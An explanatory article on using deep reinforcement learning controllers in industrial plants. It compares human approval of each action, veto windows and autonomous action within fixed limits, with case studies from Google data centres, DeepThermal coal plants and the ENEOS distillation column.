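# Deep reinforcement learning in industrial control: human approval, autonomous action and safety assurance

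## How a plant is controlled and where a learning controller fits

Industrial control keeps a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and product qualities near their intended values by continuously adjusting valves, pumps, heaters and motors as feedstock, weather and equipment change. When large continuous chemical plants appeared around 1920, people did this work by hand, with one operator for each valve. That soon became impractical, as Skogestad recounts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), and automatic controllers took over the fast, repetitive adjustments. Operators kept many of the slower choices, and they often still choose the setpoint, the target value that a control loop is meant to hold.

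Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) uses trial and reward to train a neural network to choose actions. Some plants now use it for choices that operators used to make. Whoever installs such a controller has to decide whether a person will approve each action beforehand, watch it happen, or not be involved. That decision depends a good deal on where the network sits in the control system and how fast that part of the system works.

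### The layers of control

The field devices are at the bottom level. Sensors measure the process, and actuators, mostly valves and motor drives, act on it. Both work on a timescale of about a second or less.

The regulatory layer sits directly above them and works in seconds. It consists of many small feedback loops, each of which compares one measurement with its setpoint and moves one actuator to close the gap. Most of these loops use PID control, which takes its name from its three terms (proportional, integral, derivative). If e is the setpoint minus the measurement, the controller's output is

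u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The proportional term pushes harder as the error grows. On its own it leaves a steady offset, which operators in the 1920s had to correct by hand. The integral term corrects the offset automatically because it keeps growing as long as any error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which lets the loop react early. The Taylor Instrument Company introduced the first general-purpose three-term (PID) controller in 1939, and nothing has displaced it. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of an international committee of control specialists, about half of them from industry, in which 91% of the 66 respondents credited PID with high practical impact.

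The supervisory layer works in minutes and chooses setpoints for the loops below. In refineries and petrochemical plants this is often the job of model predictive control (MPC), which 62% of the same respondents rated as high-impact. An MPC controller contains a mathematical model of the process. At each step it predicts how the plant would respond to different sequences of moves over some horizon, and it picks the cheapest sequence that respects the constraints, such as a maximum pressure. For a single variable the cost might be

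J = Σ [ q·(y − y_set)² + r·(Δu)² ]

summed over the steps of the horizon, so that the controller pays for distance from the setpoint and also for every change it makes to the input. It then carries out only the first move, takes fresh measurements and solves the whole problem again. The method depends on its model at all times, and models go stale. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, note that identifying a new one can take two weeks or more.

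Decisions become less frequent further up the control hierarchy. In an article for Control Global (2011), Skogestad gives the typical time scale as an hour for optimising one part of a site, a day for the whole site, and weeks for scheduling. At the company level, above the plant, allocation plans change weekly, monthly or quarterly, according to *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*, a section of a process control textbook.

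Each layer must act slowly enough for the one below it to settle. After a setpoint change, a simple loop covers about 63% of the distance to the new setpoint in one time constant and 98% in four. Skogestad's rule of thumb is therefore that a layer should respond at least four times more slowly than the layer beneath it, and preferably ten times. At a ratio of three or less, the layers start to interact and resonate, and control gets worse. The same rule applies to a neural network that writes setpoints. If the loop below it has a time constant of one minute, the network should have a time constant of four to ten minutes.

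Most plants are less neatly layered than this scheme. Skogestad remarks that decisions above the regulatory layer are often manual, and that industry usually has no separate optimisation layer. A learned controller that takes over the decision layer (the software that chooses setpoints or actuator moves, above the basic control loops) may therefore replace either an MPC or an operator who watches a screen and occasionally adjusts a value.

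### The safety system stands apart

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is outside the control hierarchy. It is separate equipment, ideally with its own sensors, logic unit and shutoff valves, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. For instance, a high-pressure trip might cut off the steam that heats a vessel, whatever setpoints the control layers hold. It must do this within the process safety time, the interval between a failure and the harmful event that would follow without intervention.

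The trip is separate from the control system because the control system may be what has failed. If both rely on the same pressure sensor and it sticks, the fault that drives the pressure up also keeps the trip from detecting the rise.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is deliberately simple. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, groups one class of these systems with ladder logic, the rule-based programming common in industrial controllers, as automation that involves no machine learning. A trip usually interrupts production, and an SIS does not prevent the damage a poor controller can do without crossing a trip limit, such as off-specification product, wasted energy and early valve wear.

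### Reinforcement learning on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, and part of that liquid (the reflux) runs back down. Within limits, more steam and more reflux make the products purer but raise the energy bill. Suppose an operator currently chooses the setpoints for the steam and reflux flows, and an engineer wants a learned controller to choose them every five minutes.

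The *state* is the set of readings the controller receives, which here are tray temperatures, pressure, feed rate, liquid levels and perhaps a purity analysis. The *action* is a pair of numbers, the new setpoints for reflux and steam. The *reward* is a score that the software computes after each action. Here it could be a negative number that combines penalties for impurity and steam use with a small penalty for each setpoint change. Nian, Liu and Huang (2020), in *A review On reinforcement learning*, warn that without a penalty for moving the inputs, a controller on a noisy process may change them continuously, which causes oscillation and wears the equipment. The *policy* is the trained rule that turns the state into an action.

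Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total of present and future rewards,

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Columns are slow, so the choice has consequences. With an action every five minutes and γ = 0.9, a reward one hour away counts for about 28% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about 89%, and a controller trained that way has much more reason to accept a worse reading now for a better product later.

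Nian and colleagues illustrate the search on a smaller system, a laboratory pump whose speed sets a pressure. Their controller is a table with a row for each pressure error and a column for each possible change of speed. Each entry starts at zero and estimates the long-run reward of making that change at that error. In a simplified version with five rows and three columns, the pressure starts at 15 kPa with a setpoint of 30 kPa, and the untrained controller picks an action at random and slows the pump. The pressure drops to 7.4 kPa, which gives a reward of −200, the lowest the formula allows. With a learning rate of 0.7, the entry for slowing down at that error falls from 0 to −140. The next time the same error occurs, the other two actions have higher entries. After enough repetitions, the policy is to take the action with the highest entry in each row.

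Gathering enough training data on the real pump would have taken about 23 days of continuous operation, much of it spent on random experiments. The researchers considered this unreasonable on a live process, so they trained the controller on a crude formula fitted to the pump (pressure as a quadratic function of speed) before connecting it to the real machine. There, its mean squared error was 14.2 at a setpoint of 35 kPa and 15.5 at 5 kPa. The training setpoints had clustered around 30 kPa, and the pump responds differently at low pressure.

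An engineer would train the column's policy the same way, on a process simulator, and the policy would learn the simulator's errors. The engineer could instead train it on the database of past measurements and settings that most plants keep, which records years of states, operator actions and results. This does not disturb the plant, but the records contain little evidence about moves that careful operators never made, so a policy that selects such a move is based on guesswork.

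Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a deep neural network, which takes the measurements as continuous numbers, gives a continuous action, and generalises between the situations in its training data. A table for even ten measurements, each divided into the 41 levels that Nian and colleagues used for their full pump experiment, would need 41¹⁰ rows, or more than 10¹⁶. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, observe that a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. Spielberg and colleagues use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the long-run reward of an action in a given state, and training adjusts the actor in the direction that increases this estimate.

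The drawback of using a network is that engineers can no longer read the policy from a table. Nian and colleagues point out that engineers can test the network at chosen operating conditions, but it is likely to be so nonlinear that it may still behave very differently under conditions close to those tested.

Nian and colleagues concede that a DRL policy trained on a simulator should not outperform an MPC built on the same simulator, provided the MPC finds the true optimum. They see DRL's advantage mostly in computing time. An MPC solves its problem again at every step, which may take too long on large systems or with long horizons. A DRL policy does the heavy computation during training and afterwards needs only a quick pass through the network. It could therefore run too fast for a person to check each output, which is a large part of why the question of approval arises.

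### Setpoints or valves, frozen or still learning

Plants mostly use machine learning for monitoring and advice. Most of the examples that CISA and its partners list for the operational levels of a plant are of this kind, such as detecting equipment faults, predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators. A policy whose output changes the process goes further, and it can be connected in two places.

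A policy can write setpoints for the PID loops, which still move the actuators. If the policy's software crashes, the loops can keep holding the last setpoints they received. Many plants already use MPC this way, and Nian and colleagues report that managers often do not let it manipulate actuators directly because of safety concerns. Bloor and colleagues use a learned scheduler one layer higher, where it sets economic targets for an MPC that keeps the process within its constraints.

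A policy can also move the valves directly. It then does the work of the regulatory layer, on a timescale of seconds, with no conventional loop beneath it to compensate for a bad output. Bloor and colleagues find that many researchers working at this level keep the PID controller and augment it, for example by training a network to tune its constants or by building the PID structure into the network.

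A policy can be frozen at installation or keep learning afterwards. A frozen policy is a fixed function, so engineers know that the policy running next year will be the one they tested, although the plant will have aged. A policy that keeps learning can adapt as heat exchangers foul and catalysts decay. Spielberg and colleagues presented their controller as one that learns in real time by interacting with the process, but they demonstrated it in simulation. On a real plant, continued learning changes the policy, so earlier test results no longer describe the one in use. It also usually involves exploration, which means deliberately trying actions that may turn out worse. Common MPC products already do something similar when they make random test moves on the live process to calibrate their models. Nian and colleagues note that a low learning rate makes the adaptation pointless, while a high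 one can make control unstable, especially where measurements are noisy.

Most published methods train a controller on a model of the plant and then on the plant itself, or only on the model. Bloor and colleagues describe a method for bioreactors that trains a policy at length on an approximate model and then lets it adjust to the true process. Nian and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most deep reinforcement learning had stayed in simulation and out of safety-sensitive industrial settings. The chemical company ENEOS Materials has since used a learned controller to run a working distillation column in Japan.

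### The same choices on a factory floor

The same approach applies outside the chemical industry. In a machine shop, jobs queue for a few machines, and each time a machine comes free, a person or a program has to choose the next job. The state is the queue, the due dates and the condition of the machines. The action is the choice of job, and the reward might be a penalty for every hour a job is late. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2024) review several studies of this kind of production scheduling and report higher profit, lower inventory and results competitive with the hand-written rules that schedulers commonly use.

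They also review robots that learn to grasp objects and robots that learn to work alongside people on tasks such as packaging. A robot that assembles parts by feel has to correct its grip many times a second. This resembles moving a valve, but it is even faster and a person's hand may be in the way. Dispatching a job is more like writing a setpoint, because the decision comes every few minutes, a supervisor can read it, and a wrong one causes some hours of delay. In a robot cell, light curtains and emergency stops play the role of the SIS, cutting power independently of the robot's software.

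### What happens if the person does nothing

Phrases such as "human in the loop" cover very different arrangements for human oversight of a plant. These arrangements can be distinguished by what the plant does when the operator is busy with something else, such as a telephone call.

| Arrangement | What the controller does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | Proposes an action and waits | Nothing moves; the previous settings stay in force |
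| Veto window | Announces an action and starts a timer | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
| Supervised autonomy | Acts at once, with a person watching | The action has already happened, and more follow |

In approval mode, an inattentive operator delays the controller's proposed changes. The time from a proposal to its execution is the approval latency. During this time, the column's feed may change while the reflux and steam setpoints stay the same, so an unanswered proposal is harmless only if the old setpoints are still good.

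A veto window limits the delay. But an operator's silence then counts as consent, and the software cannot detect whether the operator has checked the proposal or left the room. Designers of nuclear control rooms make a similar distinction between "operation by consent" and "operation by exception".

Under supervised autonomy, the person cannot approve or reject individual actions and can only switch the learned controller off. A fallback controller then takes over, usually a simple, familiar one such as the PID loops with fixed setpoints. This works only if the person notices the problem while the fallback still has time to deal with it.

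A plant can use different arrangements for different actions. For example, it could let the column's controller make small changes to reflux on its own but require approval for large ones. Any of the three arrangements can also include a safety filter, which is software that checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks the unsafe ones.

People hold three broad views on what a learned controller should be allowed to do. The first is that a person should approve every action before the controller takes it. The second is that the controller should act immediately and without approval, within limits that engineers set in advance. The third is that conventional controllers should run the plant, and learning should be used only outside the live control loop, for design, tuning and analysis.

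## The case for human approval of every action

Supporters of approval mode want a qualified operator who knows the plant's condition that day to agree to each new setting before it reaches the plant. Until then, the learned controller only displays the setting on a screen. Supporters don't object to the controller calculating settings, and they can accept that it often finds better ones than the operator would.

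### What the security agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency, issued joint guidance on AI in industrial plants. They advise owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater works, to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", for reasons of safety and latency.

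The safety reason is that when an AI system influences control directly, a problem can escalate before the operators are aware of it. On latency, the agencies worry that the AI system may be too slow for the equipment, especially if data has to travel to a cloud server and back. That is a good reason to keep such a system out of fast loops, but requiring human approval would only add delay, because a person is slower than any neural network.

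The agencies ask for less than approval of every action. Where AI only gives recommendations, they suggest that plants pass these through their existing change management process. Where AI actively updates control logic, they suggest intervention points, where a person is brought in because of a crossed safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change of state. Between those points the AI system would act alone. In its press release, the NSA (2025) summarized this as a human in the loop for "critical decisions". The guidance therefore supports human oversight, but not a requirement that a person approve every setpoint. It is also only advice, and legal duties of oversight come from elsewhere.

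The agencies are firmer about wanting every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe mechanism that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide beforehand how poor the AI system's outputs must become to trigger it. They should also add the new ways the plant can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI system, to their existing safety and incident procedures.

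A return to manual operation is possible only if somebody can still run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes this skill, and they list keeping people in practice as one benefit of having them in the loop. Operators get some practice if they work the controls themselves, but probably very little if they press an "accept" button all day.

### Information that never reaches the policy

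A policy acts on the readings it receives, but operators usually know things that no sensor measures. For example, they hear at shift handover that a crew will isolate part of the condenser at two o'clock, or that the feed will switch to another tank in the evening. The readings can also be wrong. If a thermometer near the bottom of the distillation column starts to read low, the policy will propose more steam, because in its training data a cool tray there meant that too much of the lighter liquid was reaching the bottom product. An operator who sees that the temperatures of the trays above and below have not changed will suspect the thermometer and reject the proposal.

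The problem remains even with many sensors. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for coal-fired power plants that uses more than 800 sensors, but parts of the boiler are too hot to measure fully, and the readings do not include the coal's chemistry.

Operators could give the policy the information it lacks. DeepThermal's operators, for example, can type in the properties of the coal. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) likewise recommends that automation in nuclear control rooms prompt people for information it cannot access. This works for information predictable enough to have its own input field. But the policy can use that field only if its training data included cases where the value varied, and a plant may have no records of running with half a condenser.

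The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its criteria for dividing work between people and machines, favours people where a function needs human knowledge and judgement, and automation where the response time is very short, the action is repetitive or the control must be very precise. Choosing the column's setpoints requires judgement, but it is also repetitive, with one proposal every five minutes, or 288 a day.

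### Errors in view, and operators who learn

Approval also shows operators a policy's mistakes before they take effect. This matters more for a neural network than for a PID loop, because testing a network at a few operating conditions reveals little about how it behaves between them. If the policy proposes doubling the steam flow to a column for no visible reason, an operator who must approve the change can reject it before the column begins to flood. The benefit depends on whether approvers notice such errors, which is an empirical question.

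Operators who review proposals also learn what the controller does well. O'Hara and colleagues want operators to have well-calibrated trust, which means knowing when to rely on the automation, when to watch it more closely and when not to use it. Operators can reasonably acquire this by spending a few weeks comparing proposals with their own judgement, and then with the results. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* gives another reason to go slowly.

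This 2026 paper notes that operators may be less willing to accept a controller, even one that performs well, if it runs the equipment quite differently from the rule-based control they are used to. In approval mode, they see the unfamiliar actions one at a time.

This argument, though, holds only until operators can tell where the controller is reliable. They then have grounds for letting it act alone there. The case for permanent approval has to rest on the information the controller lacks, since there will always be another maintenance job or faulty thermometer.

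### An approval screen, step by step

When the column's policy produces a new pair of setpoints, the software has to present them in a form that an operator with other duties can judge in about a minute.

The screen needs to show the proposed value beside the current one, for example steam going from 4.0 to 4.3 tonnes an hour with reflux unchanged. DeepThermal's screens match the layout of the plant's existing control screens and show two lines for each control variable, with the current value above the recommended one. The recommended value appears in yellow if the current setting is moderately far from it and in red if it is very far. The colour does not indicate how likely the policy is to be right, so a badly wrong policy could turn every recommended value red.

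The predicted effect comes next, for example that impurity in the bottom product will fall from 0.8% to 0.5% within 40 minutes. The policy network outputs only the action, so this forecast has to come from a process model. If engineers use the simulator that trained the policy, a simulator flaw that led to a bad action will also make the forecast for that action look good. A model from another source is a better check, even if it is cruder.

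The NRC has guidelines for a related kind of screen, the computerised procedure that recommends steps to a reactor operator. Under these guidelines, operators should be able to verify the plant data behind a recommendation, query its basis and override it. An override is easy to provide for a learned controller, but explaining the basis for its recommendations is harder. CISA and its partners regard it as an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial plants.

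A confidence estimate can partly make up for this. Engineers could adapt two measures that Zhan and colleagues used during training. One adds small random errors to a model's inputs and measures how much its predictions vary. The other estimates how common the current combination of readings and settings is in the plant's records. An operator would probably learn more from "few similar cases on record" than from a percentage alone.

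Each proposal also needs an expiry time, because the readings behind it go out of date. On the column, a proposal should lapse when the next one arrives, or sooner if the feed or the pressure changes by more than a set amount. The software should then withdraw it so that an operator cannot apply it with a late click.

The operator can accept, amend or reject a proposal. When an operator amends or rejects one, and so departs from the computer's evaluation, the NRC's guidelines recommend that any alert be advisory and not discourage the operator. A design discourages rejection if rejecting a proposal takes four clicks and a written explanation while accepting it takes one click.

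Even an accepted proposal should pass a final check. NAMUR, a German association of automation users in the process industry, sets out a sequence of checks for requests from outside optimisation software in its recommendation NE 178. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a prototype built around a single water tank. The software authenticates the sender, verifies that the sender may make such a request, and translates the request into changes to specific equipment. It then checks that the plant is ready and that the change still makes sense. For example, it refuses to close the tank's inlet valve if the water is already below the midpoint between its two limits. If any change in a request is impossible, NE 178 requires the software to reject the whole request. This rule would suit the column, where more steam without the matching reflux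 could be worse than no change.

In NE 178, NAMUR asks plants to automate the acceptance step and keep people out of it where possible, so it does not support requiring human approval of every action. The final check is just as useful after a person has approved an action.

| Operator's response | What the plant does | What the record offers for training |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Applies the proposal after a final check | The action and its real result |
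| Amend | Applies the operator's value after the same check | A preferred action and its real result |
| Reject | Keeps the current setpoints | An objection, but no result |
| No response | Keeps the current setpoints or switches to the fallback controller | Nothing about the proposal's quality |

Holding the current setpoints after a timeout, as in the last row, suits a column in steady operation, but engineers may prefer the fallback controller to take over during a feed change. Several timeouts in a row should raise an alarm, because there may be nobody at the screen.

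The log should hold the readings, the proposal, the forecast, the operator's response and the time of each. NE 178 requires a timestamp and a stored copy at every step. CISA and its partners add that the AI system should have its own identity in the log, separate from those of human and ordinary machine users. Investigators can then tell after an incident whether the policy proposed a setting or an operator typed it in.

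Engineers can also use the log to retrain the policy. The closest tested method comes from robotics. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which deals with industrial assembly, an operator can steer the robot by hand at any time during training by holding down a button. The operator's actions replace the policy's while the button is held, and the learning software trains on the corrections. Such a correction is like an amendment to a proposal. A plain rejection provides less information, because it does not show what the operator would have preferred or what the proposed action would have done.

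A policy can also learn the wrong lesson from rejections. If an operator refuses extra steam because a crew is working on the condenser, and the training data doesn't record the crew, the policy will learn to avoid extra steam at similar temperatures, even when it is the right choice. If operators chose a reason for each rejection from a short list, such as "maintenance", "suspect sensor" and "bad proposal", engineers could leave out the rejections that aren't evidence about the policy.

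### When silence means yes

A veto window uses much the same screen as an approval request but reverses the timeout rule, so the action goes ahead if the operator does not respond. The two arrangements are next to each other on the scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 and that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces. In one, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while in the other it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

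Requiring approval and allowing a veto window lead to quite different results when the operator can't review every proposal. Suppose the operator reviews 80% of the column's 288 daily proposals in time and always judges them correctly, and one proposal in a hundred is bad. If every action needs approval, about 57 good proposals lapse each day and no bad ones take effect. With a veto window, every good proposal takes effect, but so do about four bad ones a week. The better choice depends on how much benefit is lost when good proposals lapse and how much damage a bad setpoint does before somebody corrects it. Supporters of approval give priority to preventing that damage.

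Making each approval cover more also reduces the number of decisions. Some new reactors start up under what the NRC calls "operation by consent". The automation carries out one start-up sequence and stops, and the operator checks the result before authorising the next. Under "operation by exception", the automation would check its own work and continue, stopping only if it met something unexpected.

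Advance approval is harder to apply to the column than to a start-up sequence, because the sequence is known beforehand, whereas a policy chooses each action from the latest readings. An operator could approve an hour of forecast setpoints at once, but the column would then run for that hour without correcting for new measurements. The operator could instead approve a range of setpoints for the hour. That keeps the feedback, but the policy then chooses the individual setpoints, so a person no longer approves every action.

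### Google's cooling recommendations

Google used an advisory system to cool its data centres in 2016. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past temperatures, power use, pump speeds and setpoints. One group predicted the building's future power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy used by its computers. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could test a recommended action against the operating limits. Evans and Gao do not call this reinforcement learning, and the networks learned to predict rather than to act, but the system is relevant here because of how it divided the work between software and people.

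In a test on a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. It reduced the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15%, which would lower a building's PUE from 1.20 to 1.17. Evans and Gao show one typical day of testing, in which PUE fell when the recommendations were turned on and rose again when they were turned off. This reversal makes the weather an unlikely explanation for the drop, but a single day on a company's blog is weak evidence for the size of the saving.

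*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), published two years later, states that operators vetted the recommendations and implemented them, although the label "ML Control" on the chart from that day could suggest that the software operated the equipment. The operators learned from the system, for instance that it was better to spread the cooling load over more equipment. Delay and workload are the main drawbacks of human approval. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Google then moved to direct control.

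### DeepThermal in Chinese coal plants

DeepThermal uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues report its use at four large coal-fired power plants in China, where it recommends settings for the valves, baffles and other controls that determine how completely the coal burns. Its reward gives combustion efficiency a weight of 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions a weight of 0.2.

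The researchers could not experiment on a working boiler and had no accurate simulator of one. They used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy entirely on existing records, in this case one to two years of readings and operators' actions. From the same records they trained a neural network to imitate the boiler, which gave them extra, artificial cases. They then had to prevent the policy from exploiting the imitation's mistakes. They discarded cases where a small disturbance to the input changed the prediction a lot. If a remaining case looked unlike anything in the records, they reduced its reward to

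r / (1 + κ·(l − p))

where p is an estimate of how common such a case is in the records, l is the threshold below which the penalty starts, and κ sets its strength. With κ = 5, a case that falls short of the threshold by 0.2 earns half its original reward. The policy can still go beyond what operators have done before, but it has less to gain from doing so.

Training also penalized violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature, and aimed to keep the expected total penalty below a set value. This restrains the policy on average but does not guarantee that any particular recommendation is safe, so there was still reason to keep an operator between the policy and the boiler.

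The operators made every adjustment themselves. In six tests at two of the plants, most lasting between an hour and an hour and a half, they followed the policy's recommendations. The maximum rise in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, with the largest taking it from 93.34% to 93.99%. Zhan and colleagues estimate that even a 0.5% improvement saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But they quote the maximum rise, and they compared each boiler only with itself at the start of the test, so some of the gain may have come from operators paying unusually close attention to combustion.

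There were also probably too many recommendations for anyone to judge each one separately. The policy has 30 to 50 outputs, and the training records have an entry every 20 to 30 seconds. If the screen refreshed at that rate, it would show between 60 and 150 recommended values a minute. An operator can follow the values shown in red, which is useful but falls short of approving every action.

DeepThermal and Google's first system both show that operators can get good results by following a learned system's recommendations. Supporters of human approval need evidence of cases where an operator rightly refused a recommendation. Neither Google nor Zhan and colleagues report how often operators refused one, or what would have happened if they had accepted it.

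## The case for autonomous action within fixed limits

Supporters of autonomous action want people to decide earlier and less often. Before the controller starts, engineers and operators agree how far and how quickly it may move each valve or setpoint, and when it must hand control back. Within those limits, the controller acts under human supervision but doesn't need approval for each move.

Advocates of autonomous action mainly object that requiring approval saves operators little work. Reviewing a proposed adjustment carefully takes about as much work as deciding on one themselves, and a less careful review is a weaker check. A controller that acts without approval also makes the same corrections at night as during the day.

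Within fixed limits, nobody approves each move, so the limits have to be tight enough that a bad move inside them does only tolerable harm. For example, engineers might let the distillation column's policy set the steam flow anywhere between 3.6 and 4.4 tonnes an hour, and change it by at most 0.1 every five minutes. If the policy went badly wrong at 4.0, it would need four steps to reach either end, and it could go no further. Engineers can test both ends beforehand without understanding the network, which is a large advantage when nobody can interpret the policy. But 4.4 tonnes an hour may be harmless on a normal day and too much when a crew has isolated half the condenser.

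### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The main example in the chemical industry is a column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Until 2022, its operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the learned controller.

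The operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady, keep the product within specification, and heat the column with as much waste heat as possible to reduce its use of fresh steam. These aims conflict, and the weather makes all of them harder to meet. Yokogawa (2022) names rain and snow as major causes of trouble because they change the air temperature suddenly.

The plant had tried to automate the job. In Yokogawa's customer case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that neither the distributed control system (DCS, the networked computers that run a plant's loops and operator screens) nor advanced process control (APC, a family of methods that includes MPC) could handle the two valves. They add that the learned controller can work both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do.

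Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. It looked for a process with frequent operator actions, a clear objective, useful data and the potential for worthwhile gains in stability, quality and energy use. The learned controller therefore took over from operators rather than from an MPC.

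The 15-minute interval gives an operator plenty of time to approve a valve move, and the operators at Yokkaichi did so for six months. Autonomy relieved them of a repetitive task and perhaps made control more consistent, but ENEOS did not need it for speed.

### From simulator to direct control

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. JSR, the chemical company that owned the plant until April 2022, assessed safety and supplied the plant knowledge, while Yokogawa built the AI system. So the company that judged whether the controller was safe enough was also responsible for the column, although it worked closely with the vendor.

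The team first built a dynamic simulator of the column and trained the policy on it. Engineers then ran the policy against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it would have responded to problems. They also ran it on live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or could not see a clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training.

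When the policy would have acted differently from the operators, past data do not contain the result, so engineers have to estimate it using a model or their own judgement.

For the next six months, the policy ran in a temporary approval mode, in which it recommended valve positions and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, six months would produce about 17,500 recommendations, each with an operator's response. A count of the refusals, with reasons, would give supporters of permanent approval the evidence they lack, but the companies' accounts of the project do not include one. Sakura credits the long review with reducing risk and helping operators understand and trust the model.

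The controller moved the valves itself only after that. As Sakura put it, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits confined its outputs, and the plant's alarms, interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to ordinary DCS operation, and the team had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

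ENEOS and Yokogawa do not give the numerical limits in these accounts, so it is hard to judge how much of the safety came from the policy and how much from the limits. The policy would deserve more credit if it rarely reached the limits than if they often corrected its actions.

Each stage dealt with a different kind of error. Training in a simulator kept the policy's early mistakes from harming anything. Review by engineers could catch strange strategies, including those that worked only because the simulator was wrong. The months of manual entry tested the policy on the real column while a person could still refuse each move. Direct control then tested, more fully than manual entry could, how the column behaves when every action takes effect immediately, including actions an operator would have delayed or skipped.

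### Forty per cent less steam, compared with what?

The controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in that time. Yokogawa made a slightly weaker claim in 2022, that operators needed only to monitor and "basically, no human intervention was required". At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustment in 840 hours.

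The five-week winter test gave little evidence of how the controller would perform in summer. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C and the composition of the feed changed daily. ENEOS then formally adopted the controller, as Yokogawa (2023) announced in March of that year. By 2026, according to Sakura, it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

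The most quoted figure is a 40% cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions. Like the other results, it comes from the companies. The comparison is with manual control, so it does not show that reinforcement learning beats a good MPC. The failed attempts with APC suggest that a good MPC was not easy to build for this column, but they don't rule one out. An MPC that used the same detailed simulator as its model might have done as well.

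The 40% saving is also measured only against the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement. If that was a quarter of all the steam the column used, for example, the saving for the whole column would be 10%. The case study and Control Global both leave out this qualification.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the policy stayed the same. In 2023 the company said the same model could remain in use after ENEOS modified the plant during the shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. The case study describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the case study is right, the four-year record covers more than one version of the policy.

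The lack of learning on the live column is not necessarily a weakness, because the controller can still improve through new versions. The staff describe building a new model while keeping the current one to return to if the new one fails. Engineers can test each version before it takes over.

The current model keeps the level within 5% of its target. The staff want to narrow this to about 2%, which they expect would reduce the operators' workload further.

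### How FKDPP works

The controller's training algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 and tried it on a training rig with three water tanks before using it in a plant.

Dynamic policy programming is a way of training a policy in cautious steps. The policy gives every available action a probability, and each round of training adjusts the probabilities according to

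new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η·Q)

where Q is the latest estimate of the action's long-run reward in that situation and η sets how strongly the policy responds to it. Suppose there are three possible moves for a valve, each with a probability of one third, and the latest estimate rates "open slightly" one point above the other two. With η = 0.5, its probability rises to 45%. If the next round gives the same result, it rises to 58%.

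The table-based controller for the laboratory pump would have switched immediately to the action it estimated to be best. This is faster when the estimate is right, but early estimates are often wrong, and a policy that keeps switching between actions may never settle. If the policy changes in small steps, one misleading result does limited damage and later results can correct it.

The kernel is how the algorithm generalises from situations it has met to similar ones. It is a formula that scores the similarity of two sets of readings, and a common choice is

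k(s, s′) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two sets and σ is a width that the engineer chooses. Readings one width apart score 0.61, while readings three widths apart score 0.01. To estimate the value of an action in a new situation, the algorithm adds up weights learned from stored samples, each multiplied by its similarity to the new situation. Nearby experience therefore counts for a lot and distant experience for almost nothing.

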